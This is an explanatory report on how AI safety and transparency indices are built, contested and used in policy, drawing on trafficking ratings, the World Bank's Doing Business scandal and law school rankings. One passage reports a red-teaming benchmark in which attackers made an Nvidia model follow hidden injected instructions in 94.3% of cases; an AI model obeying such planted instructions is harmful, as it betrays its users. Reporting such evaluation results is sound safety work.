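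When no consistent order exists, the researchers recommend looking for a model that beats every other model. If there isn't one, they would publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. A public body choosing a supplier could use this shortlist without claiming to know which model ranks first.

### When campaigners keep the score

One of the ten information sharing indicators in the AI Safety Index records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Another of the ten records whether a company answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore improve its record on two of the ten indicators by doing what the institute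 asks.

People who think that nobody can control a superintelligence will see a company's endorsement of a ban as good evidence of caution. Others may see it as a political test, since a company could run excellent safety checks and still consider a ban unwise or unenforceable. The endorsement is also an odd measure of how openly a company shares information, and the institute could have put it under existential safety, which is closer to its subject.

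The effect on the scores is small but not always negligible. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, the difference between an F and an A on one of them would be worth 4/60, or about 0.07 points, in the overall score, and OpenAI needs only 0.02 more points for a C+. The ranking is less sensitive. Ranked by letter grades, all nine companies stay in the same order even when the entire information sharing domain is left out, so this indicator can't explain why Anthropic leads or why Mistral comes last.

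The institute campaigns openly. Its home page lists the index among its recent projects, next to a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and a campaign called "Protect What's Human". When the July edition came out, Max Tegmark told Krishan that the race between companies could only end well with "binding safety standards on everyone". Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, called corporate self-governance inadequate. Both may be right, and the grades may have convinced them. But low grades also help the institute make its case, so critics will ask whether the people who chose the questions wanted a particular answer.

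The institute's best defence is that it publishes the evidence and leaves the grading to outside reviewers, who are free to ignore the superintelligence indicator. Other people can check the evidence sheets and find mistakes, which they couldn't do with only a table of grades. Tegmark also showed some restraint by declining to speculate when Krishan asked whether the top companies did well because they were American or because they were rich and experienced.

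These protections apply more to the grades than to the choice of what is graded. The institute selects the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, two of whom founded organisations that campaign on AI or its risks. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the campaigners on the panel grade differently from the others. Reviewers grade whole domains, so to remove the disputed indicator from the results, the institute would have to ask them to grade that domain again.

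A publisher that doesn't campaign may have other interests. Gray Swan, for example, is a business that developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes AI models as well as chips. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. One of Nvidia's models did worst on hidden instructions, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. That result is some evidence against favouritism towards Nvidia, but it doesn't rule out subtler forms.

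Andrea Saltelli, a statistician who worked on these methods at the European Commission, thought it was normal for composite indicators to mix purposes. Saltelli (2007), in *Composite Indicators between Analysis and Advocacy*, placed them between analysis and advocacy. In later work, *Advocacy, analysis and quality. The Bermuda triangle of Statistics*, he and Michaela Saisana added quality as a third dimension and described such indicators as giving a voice to many different groups and their values. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Fallacies of rankings and ratings*, stress that the three dimensions aren't independent. Advocacy is easy to dismiss if its numbers are careless, and careful analysis may find few readers if it doesn't argue for anything.

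On this view, readers shouldn't reject the institute's index just because the institute campaigns, or Mistral's complaint just because the company sells AI. A better test is whether people with different values reach similar findings from the same evidence. The grading sheets are public, so an organisation that opposes a ban on superintelligence could give them to its own panel, let the panel remove any indicators it considers political, and publish the resulting grades. If both panels ranked the companies in roughly the same order, the institute's campaigning would matter much less. If they didn't, readers would at least learn which companies' ranks depend on the choice of panel and indicators.

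## How do contested indices come to influence policy?

Governments often act on an index while experts are still arguing about its method. The best evidence comes from two disputed country ratings, one on human trafficking and one on business regulation. In both cases, governments changed laws or procedures in ways that would improve their ratings. AI indices are newer, and their publishers have less power. There is good evidence that one led companies to publish more information, but much weaker evidence that any has shaped a law.

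### Five routes from a score to a decision

Suppose the newspaper's index ranks Birch below Aster, and Birch's managers think the weights are silly. The ranking could still affect what Birch does, or what the law requires of it, in several ways:

1. Other reporters repeat the ranking. Customers and job applicants read it, and the managers want a better result next year.
2. Birch's safety staff, who have wanted a stronger whistleblowing policy for years, show the board the low score. The executive responsible for the policy is embarrassed and agrees to change it.
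3. An investor or a buyer who has no time to study AI safety uses the ranking as a shortcut.
4. A lawmaker wants companies to report accidents quickly, and has to define an accident and set a deadline. The newspaper has already done both, so the lawmaker copies its definitions and ignores the ranking.
5. A government writes the score into a rule. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, has chosen countries partly by whether they scored above the median on indicators that other organisations produced.

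*Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) describes how indices influence governments in similar ways, through voters and campaign groups, officials' embarrassment, and markets. For example, when the United States raised Pakistan's grade on human trafficking, Pakistan's interior ministry announced the upgrade in a press release that credited its minister.

Citations of an index are much easier to find than evidence that it affected policy. A senator who quotes a newspaper's ranking in a hearing may have made up their mind months earlier. Showing that the ranking had an effect requires evidence that the senator would otherwise have acted differently, such as a draft law that changed after the ranking came out.

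### Grades for fighting human trafficking

The US State Department has graded other governments' efforts against human trafficking every year since 2001. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a watch list between Tier 2 and Tier 3. Kelley and Simmons call the grades "hardly scientific". The share of countries that had made trafficking a crime rose from under 10% when the grading began to roughly 70% about a decade later.

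That increase alone doesn't show that the grades worked, because a United Nations treaty adopted in 2000 also required its members to criminalize trafficking. Kelley and Simmons therefore tested whether countries in the US report changed their laws sooner than countries outside it. They followed about 160 countries from 2000 to 2011, and counted a country as having changed its law once it banned every form of trafficking and set substantial minimum sentences.

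The study used a Cox model, which estimates how likely a country is to change its law in a given year if it hasn't already. The model accounted for factors such as whether a country had ratified the treaty, how many of its neighbours had already changed their laws and how many women sat in its parliament. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to change their law in any given year as comparable countries outside it. For example, if 3% of countries outside the report changed their law in one year (an invented figure), about 11% of comparable countries in the report would have done so.

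| Grade | Likelihood of changing the law, compared with countries outside the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times, statistically weak |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

Countries with the two worst grades acted fastest. Tier 1 countries also acted faster than countries outside the report, possibly because they wanted to keep their good grade. When a country first dropped to the watch list or below, it became roughly twice as likely to change the law, but the increase was clear only in the third year. That delay is plausible because criminal laws take time to pass.

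The State Department didn't assign grades at random, so this pattern could have other causes. If it had given bad grades to countries that were already about to act, the grades would look more powerful than they were. It apparently did this with Jordan, where a new law had long been stalled. Kelley and Simmons looked for signs that it did the same elsewhere and found none. A country's inclusion in the report depended mostly on how much information was available and how serious its trafficking problem was. The main results also held when they left out EU members or the report's first four years. Even so, they claim only to show that an effect is plausible.

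Countries also faced pressure beyond the grades. American embassy staff collected information from local officials, the report included written criticism of each country, and from 2004 a country with a bad grade could lose US aid, although this rarely happened. Inclusion was linked to new laws even in countries that received no US aid, but the link was weaker, at about 2.2 times, and less certain statistically. The study is therefore good evidence about monitoring and grading by a powerful government. It can't show that a letter grade from a campaign group would have the same effect, or that the new laws reduced trafficking.

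### The World Bank's business ranking

The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, published a ranking of countries by how easy it was to do business there. It mostly rewarded governments for reducing the time and cost of procedures such as registering a company. The first full ranking came out in 2006, and the bank ended it in 2021 after investigations into manipulated data.

Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, collected several kinds of evidence of the ranking's influence, starting with politicians' statements. In English-language news stories from 2016, they found senior officials from 26 countries discussing the ranking. Officials from half of those countries had publicly promised to reach a particular rank. Russia's president, for example, wanted his country to rise from 120th to 20th by 2018.

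India is their most detailed case. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that India would climb from around 130th to 50th in the bank's ranking, and later aimed for 30th. About a month after the first announcement, a government department published 46 proposals that followed the bank's indicators almost exactly. The government then cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one. It also worked with the bank to rank India's own states, and the finance minister attacked a political opponent because his state ranked only 21st.

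This is strong evidence that the ranking influenced which reforms India chose, but weaker evidence that it made India reform at all. Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have been a reformer anyway.

More than 50 governments had committees that used the bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. Each reform also moved them up the ranking by about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 elsewhere, which suggests they picked reforms the bank would count. But governments that already wanted to deregulate were probably more likely to set up a committee. The researchers also couldn't find out when each committee started, so some reforms may have come before the committees.

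Finally, Doshi and colleagues tested whether reform sped up after the first full ranking. They looked at four measures of how hard it is to start a business. All four were already improving, and two improved faster from 2006. The number of procedures was about 2% lower, and the cost about 5% lower, than the existing trend and the previous year's figure would predict. Both results are statistically weak, because changes at least that large would occur by chance between 5% and 10% of the time.

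The test also has no comparison group, because it treats every country as ranked from 2006 onwards. Anything else that changed around the world that year could explain the difference. But the bank had been publishing its data since 2002 and had listed the best and worst countries in 2005. Governments may have started to react before 2006, which would make the change that year look smaller than the ranking's full effect.

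### Does a rank change investors' minds?

Many leaders said that a higher rank would attract investment. This is hard to test with data on real investment, because a country with a good rank may also have good business conditions. Doshi and colleagues used an experiment to separate the effect of rank from the effect of business conditions.

The researchers recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States, all with more than five years' experience. Everyone read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy: 7% growth, 6% inflation, 10% unemployment and an income of $6,000 per person. The researchers randomly assigned the investors to three groups. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another learned that it ranked 130th, and the third received no rank. All the investors then rated how likely they were to recommend investing, on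 a scale from 1 to 7.

| Comparison | Difference in average answer | p-value | Difference after allowing for investors' backgrounds | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 30th, compared with 130th | 1.13 points | 0.001 | 1.11 points | 0.004 |
| No rank given, compared with 130th | 0.98 points | 0.002 | 0.59 points | 0.096 |
| Ranked 30th, compared with no rank given | 0.15 points | 0.679 | 0.40 points | 0.332 |

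The bad rank put investors off, while the good rank made little difference compared with no rank at all. The harm from a bad rank is less certain than Doshi and colleagues suggest. They write that it was significant at the 1% level in all four of their tests, but their table gives a p-value of 0.096 for the test that allows for investors' backgrounds. This means that a difference at least this large would have a 9.6% probability if the rank had no effect.

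Because investors were randomly assigned to groups, the experiment gives good evidence that the rank itself changed what they said, though it doesn't show what they would do with real money. The investors had only four other facts about the country, and someone with a hundred pages of research might barely notice the rank. Nobody told them that experts disputed the ranking, so the experiment also can't show whether criticism would have weakened the rank's effect.

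### What companies published for the transparency index

The best evidence that an AI index has had an effect comes from the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues report that every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 published something new. New information earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points.

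Much of the information companies disclosed concerned computing power, the human labour used to prepare training data, and how companies enforce their rules for users. Several companies disclosed for the first time how many calculations they had used to train their main model. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing their reports.

The index is by far the most likely reason this information came out when it did, because it appeared in reports the index team had requested, in answer to the team's questions. However, there was no comparison group here either, and companies might have released some of these facts anyway.

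The effect may not have lasted, since far fewer companies agreed to write a report in 2025. The new disclosures also don't show that any company became more careful. A company that announces that it used no human labour to prepare its data gives the public useful information without changing how it makes its models.

The 2025 results may show how far concern about reputation motivates companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked between fourth and ninth of 13 companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. This would fit the investor experiment, where only the bad rank made a clear difference. But companies that ignored the index could also end up in the middle.

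The effects of the AI Safety Index are harder to identify. Meta published a more detailed safety framework before its rank rose in July 2026, and may have done so to improve its grade. But the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The published evidence doesn't separate the influence of the grades from that of the deadlines.

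### Did lawmakers copy the transparency index?

Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 index was incorporated into "major AI policy efforts". They name the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, but in that passage they don't identify any provision that came from the index.

The bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023). Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced it that December, two months after the index came out, so they could have used the index, but the text never mentions it. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to set disclosure standards, and it lists information the agency should consider. In March 2026, Beyer and two other sponsors introduced a new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), and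 its list of required disclosures doesn't mention the index either.

The subjects do overlap:

| Subject | Transparency index, 2023 | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and makeup of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human labour behind the data | Yes | Partly, through how companies label data | No |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy use and environmental impact | Yes | No | No |
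| Tests for risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handling of users' data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on society and the economy | Yes | No | No |

This overlap is weak evidence of copying. The index team drew its original questions from earlier research on AI transparency, and the bill's drafters could have read the same research. The drafters also had their own reasons for asking about training data, since the 2023 bill opens with lawsuits over copyright and complaints about inaccurate and biased answers from AI models. A shared unusual phrase or odd question would be better evidence than shared subjects as obvious as training data and computing power.

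The lawmakers also departed from one of the index's most disputed choices, which is to score open and closed models with the same questions. The 2023 bill directed the agency to consider separate rules for open-source models, and the 2026 bill exempts fully open-source models altogether.

Companies may have had as much influence on the bill as the index did. Beyer told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, that the sponsors had spoken many times with the makers of foundation models. The industry wants one federal transparency rule instead of several state rules. Neither version of the bill can yet count as a change in the law. The first was still in committee when that Congress ended, according to LegiList's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023*, and the second also started in committee.

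The EU can't have taken the idea of disclosure duties for foundation models from the first index, because the European Parliament's negotiating position already included them in June 2023, four months before the index appeared. The index could still have influenced details that negotiators settled later. Checking this would require comparing the drafts from before and after October 2023 and asking the negotiators what they had read.

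The evidence does not support saying that the index was "incorporated" into these texts, though people who worked on them may well have known it and found it useful. The people making the claim also have an interest in showing that their own index mattered.

### How laws shape the indices

Governments also influence index makers. The AI Safety Index's grading sheets include legal provisions from the EU's code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though only as context for reviewers.

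Government initiatives also supply some of the indicators. Three of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain record whether a company has signed the EU's code, reported to the G7 group of wealthy democracies on how it manages AI risks, or joined the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

This makes it harder to work out who influenced whom. If the index and a future law set the same standard for companies, lawmakers may have drawn on the index, or both may be based on an earlier law. It also creates a risk of circular support, because a legislator might say that independent experts' conclusions match SB 53, even though those experts could see parts of the law as they graded.

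Including the laws is still useful because it helps reviewers judge whether a company is doing more than the law requires, and helps officials find evidence related to a particular duty.

### Why criticism seldom stops an index

One explanation is that an index is already available when officials have to make a decision. India fits this well, since officials who had to produce reforms quickly could work from the World Bank's list. AI regulators could face similar pressure. The 2023 bill would have given the Federal Trade Commission nine months to write its standards, and an agency with a short deadline would probably start from an existing list of questions. But the bill never passed and this is a guess, so the evidence for this explanation is mainly the Indian case, which did not involve AI.

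There is less support for the explanation that contested indices stay influential because collecting the data for a better one may take years. Between 2010 and 2017, the World Bank's ranking received 65% of the online media mentions that Doshi and colleagues counted for eight business indices. Other measures of competitiveness were already appearing in the late 1990s, so the ranking's lead didn't come from being first.

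The World Bank's authority and its large annual press campaign probably mattered more than a head start. Broome, Homolar and Kranke argue in *Bad science* that international organisations gain influence by producing knowledge that people widely accept as legitimate. The publishers of AI indices lack the bank's standing with governments, but a head start might matter more in a field where the 2025 transparency index alone took its team a year.

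The best-supported explanation is that users want a comparison more than a correct total. Critics had shown that the bank's ranking, which mostly measured formal rules, had little to do with how long procedures took in practice, but presidents and ministers still set targets for their countries' ranks. In 2005 the bank's own staff wrote that the main advantage of a single rank was that politicians and journalists understood it easily. The investor experiment partly supports this explanation, because investors responded to a bare number. A direct test would give half the investors a short account of the ranking's flaws and see whether the number still affected their answers.

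Criticism might even help an index by publicising it, though this explanation is untested. Kelley and Simmons treat disputes about a rating as a sign of its influence, since people rarely attack an index that nobody uses. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the attacks add to the influence. When India climbed 30 places, the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said that Modi should ask ordinary Indians whether doing business had become easier. His speeches kept the ranking in the news, but there is no evidence that they made it more powerful.

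Criticism may also stop more indices than it seems to. A 2008 survey counted 178 indices that measured countries, but researchers study the few that became famous. An index abandoned in its first year because of criticism leaves little to study. Criticism can also change an index that survives. After trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected that the World Bank's business ranking ignored the effects of deregulation on workers, the Bank eventually removed the parts about labour rules, and governments kept competing on the rest.

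## What happens when those being scored adapt to the index?

Most publishers of AI safety scores want companies and governments to change their behaviour in response, an effect known as reactivity. But some changes make the score less accurate. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

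Suppose that Birch, the lower-ranked of the two fictional companies, runs 100 safety tests a year and outsiders carry out 60 of them. Its managers want the 90 points that Aster gets for outside testing. They could respond in four ways:

1. Hand 30 of the in-house tests to competent outsiders, which is a real improvement.
2. Pay outsiders to run 300 trivial extra tests. Outsiders then carry out 360 of 400 tests, or 90%, but nobody learns anything new about Birch's models.
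3. Put pressure on the newspaper, for example by threatening to stop advertising in it.
4. Withdraw, by refusing to answer the newspaper's questions.

The first two responses both raise Birch's total from 60 to 70, level with Aster, and the newspaper can't tell from the percentage which one Birch chose. Before the index existed, a high share of outside tests was probably a fair sign of a careful company, because no company had a reason to inflate it.

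### Law schools that disliked their ranking

American law schools have been adapting to the U.S. News & World Report ranking for decades. The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Nelson Espeland interviewed 137 law school administrators and faculty members about it. They found that most schools had strategies for manipulating their rank and that many spent heavily to compete with one another, according to the ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*.

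Some schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores, because those scores counted in the ranking. Others put weaker applicants in part-time programmes, because the magazine didn't count part-time students' scores at the time. Schools also sent expensive brochures to the people who rated their reputations.

Schools also gamed their job figures. GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about the two sociologists' book, describes how the magazine and the American Bar Association tightened their rules so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one at a law firm. Sauder didn't expect this to end the problem, because schools found new ways to game each improved measure.

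Deans who considered the ranking arbitrary still used it to make decisions. Applicants and employers read it, so a dean who ignored it risked losing good students, which could lower the school's rank further. The interviews are good evidence of how schools behaved, but they can't show how much each tactic changed a school's rank or whether students learned less.

Schools couldn't get out of the U.S. News ranking by withdrawing, either. In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop supplying data, and dozens of others followed. The magazine changed its method and ranked them using public information, and Yale still came first, tied with Stanford.

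### How the World Bank altered its own ranking

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report is the best-documented case of pressure on the organization that produces an index. The bank asked experts in each country what rules a hypothetical local firm would face if it obeyed every regulation. An internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), counted about 490,000 data points a year. Staff reduced these to 41 indicators in ten topics, and then to one rank for each of 190 countries.

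In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China's support mattered. China ranked 78th in the bank's Doing Business index, and its officials complained that the ranking ignored their reforms. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China fell to 85th because countries with similar ranks had improved more.

Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe what happened next in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. The bank had hired their law firm, WilmerHale, and they interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if staff added Hong Kong's data to China's. China would have risen to 70th, but the bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff also considered using only the better of Beijing's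 and Shanghai's results, but that rule would also have helped China's competitors.

Finally, a few team leaders looked for data points they could justify changing without affecting other countries, and changed three. One change gave China more credit for a law on secured loans, about which experts had disagreed. China's score rose by nearly one point out of 100, enough to put it back in 78th place.

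The investigators found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes. They concluded that Georgieva had played a key role and had brought in her adviser Simeon Djankov, one of the ranking's founders. Both denied that he had been involved in this way, but the investigators found the staff's account more credible. Georgieva publicly rejected the findings about her. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board kept her in the job after its own review.

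A draft list of the most improved countries for the 2020 edition put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the bank's research department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. A staff member went to Jordan and confirmed its data, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One change gave Saudi Arabia 4 points rather than 3 on an index of legal rights in lending. This raised its score for that topic by 5 out of 100 and, because the ten topics counted equally, its total score by half a point.

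Azerbaijan's score went in the other direction. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the people who answered the bank's questions, and had the team leave out three of its reforms. Although an internal check had confirmed most of Azerbaijan's data, the country lost nearly two points and its place among the most improved.

The corrections put China back in 85th place and Azerbaijan among the ten most improved countries, according to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. Saudi Arabia lost first place on that list.

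### Why the bank's checks failed

Three people on the team were supposed to review each set of data. But the World Bank auditors found that five of the nine irregular changes staff eventually reported had passed this review. Across three editions, staff made 112 changes after circulating the draft to the rest of the bank, none with documented approval from senior managers. The nine irregular changes were the only ones without a properly documented reason.

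Nine of the 15 team members the auditors interviewed said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight said they had manipulated it. Many were afraid to complain. Machen and colleagues report that Djankov told a team meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Staff came forward in June 2020, after he had left.

The World Bank (2020) at first planned to keep the ranking, and said in December that the next edition would come out within months. On 16 September 2021, the day it released the law firm's findings, the World Bank (2021) announced that it was ending the report. The Charter Cities Institute wanted the bank to reform the project instead, arguing that the project's information about business rules was still valuable.

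### Which faults lay in the formula?

The bank had also asked six economists to review its method. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, found serious faults that would have remained even if nobody had altered the data. The table combines their main criticisms with those of the investigators.

| Fault | Type | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts described the law on paper, not what firms experienced | Formula | Survey a representative sample of firms |
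| The indicators mostly left out what governments provide, such as transport and skilled workers | Formula | Measure public services as well as costs |
| Arbitrary weights combined very different topics | Formula | Publish the indicators without a total or ranking |
| Senior managers could press staff to change results | Governance | Keep ranks inside the team until the report is final, and have outsiders audit the data |
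| Unwritten customs governed late changes | Governance | Write the rules down and require senior approval |
| The bank sold advice to governments that it ranked | Governance | Separate the two activities |

Even if honest managers had published China's rank as 85th, it would have been a poor guide to what ordinary Chinese firms faced. A better formula also wouldn't have protected staff from their managers.

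The two kinds of fault made each other worse. A government has little reason to lobby over one of 490,000 data points but a strong reason to lobby over its rank, and three data points were enough to move China seven places. Alfaro and colleagues think that ranking countries invites outside interference. They also heard that some governments made easy technical changes to improve their ranks, which is the second of Birch's options. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had been right to worry about how easily people could manipulate the ranks.

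Selling advice gave the bank a different incentive to favour a country. Saudi Arabia had bought a series of advisory projects from the bank, some on subjects the ranking covered, so a better result for the country would also make the bank's advice look effective. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the economists called the practice "an apparent conflict of interest".

### What changed in Business Ready

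The World Bank announced in November 2021 that it would publish a replacement for its Doing Business index in about two years. The Bretton Woods Project was sceptical in *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated as World Bank announces rebranding* (2021). By May 2022, the draft plan gave more balanced attention to public and private interests, according to Forum New Economy's *Rethinking the World Bank’s Doing Business Index* (2022).

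Business Ready, the World Bank's replacement for Doing Business, first came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for regulations, for public services and for how efficiently both work in practice, with no overall ranking. It surveys firms as well as experts. The bank publishes a manual of its procedures and enough detailed data for outsiders to recalculate the scores.

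These changes address several of the faults. Without an overall rank, a government has less to gain from one altered data point, though a newspaper can still average the three scores and print its own ranking. Public data make unexplained changes and arithmetic errors easier to find. But outsiders would struggle to notice if staff changed a legal judgement before publication and the new one was plausible, as with the credit for China's loan law. An auditor would need access to the earlier drafts, and staff would need to be able to object without losing their jobs.

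### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also rise without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks were really measuring a model's general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They standardised the scores and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation and served as a score for general capability. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

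| Benchmark of alignment with human preferences | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, in which AI models grade conversations | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. They point out that pairs of capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5%, so the two alignment benchmarks look much like additional capability tests. That comparison slightly overstates their case, because a combination of 12 tests is less noisy than a single test. If the combination captures 70.8% of the variation in the tests, a typical capability test should have a correlation of about 84% with it (the square root of 0.708). Both alignment benchmarks fall below that, Chatbot Arena by a wide margin. Both benchmarks also mostly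 measure whether people like a model's answers, which many safety researchers wouldn't call safety.

When a safety score correlates highly with capability, a rising score is weak evidence that a company has worked on safety, because training a larger model could also have raised it. The score may still be accurate, since a more capable model may really make fewer accidental mistakes.

The percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier, which are now far behind the leading systems. Some newer tests separate safety from capability more clearly, so Gemini 3 Pro could lead the Center for AI Safety's skills leaderboards and still come ninth on risk. The center employed most of the researchers behind the 2024 study, so the clearer separation may partly result from their own advice. One model's results can't establish how common the problem is today, which would require repeating the calculation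 with current models and benchmarks, including the four benchmark collections that the AI Safety Index uses. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

### Did companies respond to the AI Safety Index?

Max Tegmark told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it, after showing almost no interest at first. But the number of respondents was five in both December 2025 and July 2026, although the index covered one more company in July. At least one of the July respondents was new, since xAI had dropped out.

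Three changes between those editions might look like responses to the index.

xAI had answered the survey in every edition since the first, but it didn't answer in 2026. Its score fell by 0.52 points, far more than the single indicator for answering the survey is likely to explain. The missing answers may have hurt xAI in other domains too. The institute doesn't give xAI's reasons, so nobody outside the company can say whether it was avoiding the index or simply didn't get round to the survey.

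Meta's rise from sixth to fourth is even weaker evidence. Its score increased from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because the companies that had been just above it fell to 0.88 or lower. Meta's fuller safety framework probably helped its score. But to explain the whole increase, the framework would have had to raise Meta's score in that domain by about 1.3 points, from an F to its current C-. Other changes may have contributed, such as a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks.

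Legal deadlines could explain the new framework equally well. The Future of Life Institute also lists xAI among the companies that updated their frameworks as those deadlines approached. xAI ignored the survey in the same period, which hints that the law mattered more to it than the grade did.

The third change goes against what the institute wanted. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors did, so competition is a more likely cause than the index. The reviewers criticised the retreat severely, but it did little damage to the companies' overall scores. None of the four scores fell by more than 0.07 points, and Meta's rose. Improvements elsewhere may have made up for the weaker pledges.

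### What evidence would show an effect?

The simplest evidence would be internal documents, such as a board paper that recommends a new policy because of the index. Companies rarely publish these, though former employees or a court case might reveal them.

A comparison group would be more informative. Mistral received its first grade in July 2026, so researchers could compare its policies over the next year or two with those of similar developers outside the index. They would have to be cautious about the result because it would rest on only one newly graded company.

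The institute could also run an experiment with the advice it gives each company. Suppose it drew up 60 recommendations, published a random 30 and held back the rest until the next edition. If companies followed 9 of the published recommendations and 3 of the others (these numbers are invented), the advice probably prompted about 6 of the 9 changes. Legal deadlines and competition would affect both groups, so they couldn't easily explain the difference. But companies would get some useful advice six months late.

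None of this would show whether the changes were real improvements. To find out, the institute could check practices it doesn't score. For example, if a company started paying for outside tests, a reviewer could ask whether the testers had found any problems and whether the company had fixed them. A company that had changed only what the index counts would have little evidence of either.

### Is it useful if a company publishes only for the score?

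There is a good case that disclosure helps even when a company does it to get a better grade. Once a company publishes a commitment, its employees can quote it, journalists can compare it with what the company does, and California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Because four companies had put their original pledges in writing, for example, the reviewers could see that they had since weakened them.

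A company that expects an index to check whether it keeps its promises may word them too vaguely for anyone to show that it broke them. "We will take appropriate measures" is safer for the company than "we will not release a model that passes this test". The Future of Life Institute found that companies' new safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or didn't make clear who had the authority to decide. It also criticised xAI for having no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. An index can discourage vague promises by giving credit only for commitments specific enough to check.

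An index also has to avoid penalizing a broken promise more than the absence of any promise, or companies will learn not to make promises. The July 2026 grades avoid this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got between a C and a B- for their safety frameworks despite weakening their pledges, while the four companies with no published framework got a D- or an F.

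## Can a government rely on an index and keep it open to challenge?

A company can usually ignore a safety grade it dislikes, but not once a government uses the grade to award contracts. The company then needs to know the rule in advance, and officials need a grade that stays the same long enough to act on, so it can't change after every complaint. But any index contains mistakes and disputed weights, so people also need a way to get it changed. Otherwise, a supplier may lose a contract because of a typing error on a grading sheet.

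A government can partly solve this problem by basing its decision on one fixed edition of the index, while the index itself stays open to revision. A city, for example, could announce that it will use the edition in force on 1 September, correct any factual errors that would change the outcome before it signs, and leave arguments about weights to the next edition. This would deal with factual errors such as an impossible benchmark average, but not with the objections of a company such as Mistral, which disputes the questions themselves.

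### Three ways to use a disputed score

A government could officially adopt one index, so that everybody faces the same published rule. A small agency without AI experts can apply it, an official can't quietly favour a friend's company, and those being scored know what to work on. In the Atlantic Council's *The ‘MCC Effect’ is real. The Trump administration must not overlook it*, a former US ambassador to Côte d'Ivoire gives an example of this working well. In 2011 the country was far from passing the scorecard that the United States uses to choose countries for large aid grants. Its president made passing a priority, and the country succeeded within a few years. It later won a grant that grew to more than $536 million. This is a supporter's account, and the president, a former senior official at the International Monetary Fund, may have wanted the same reforms anyway.

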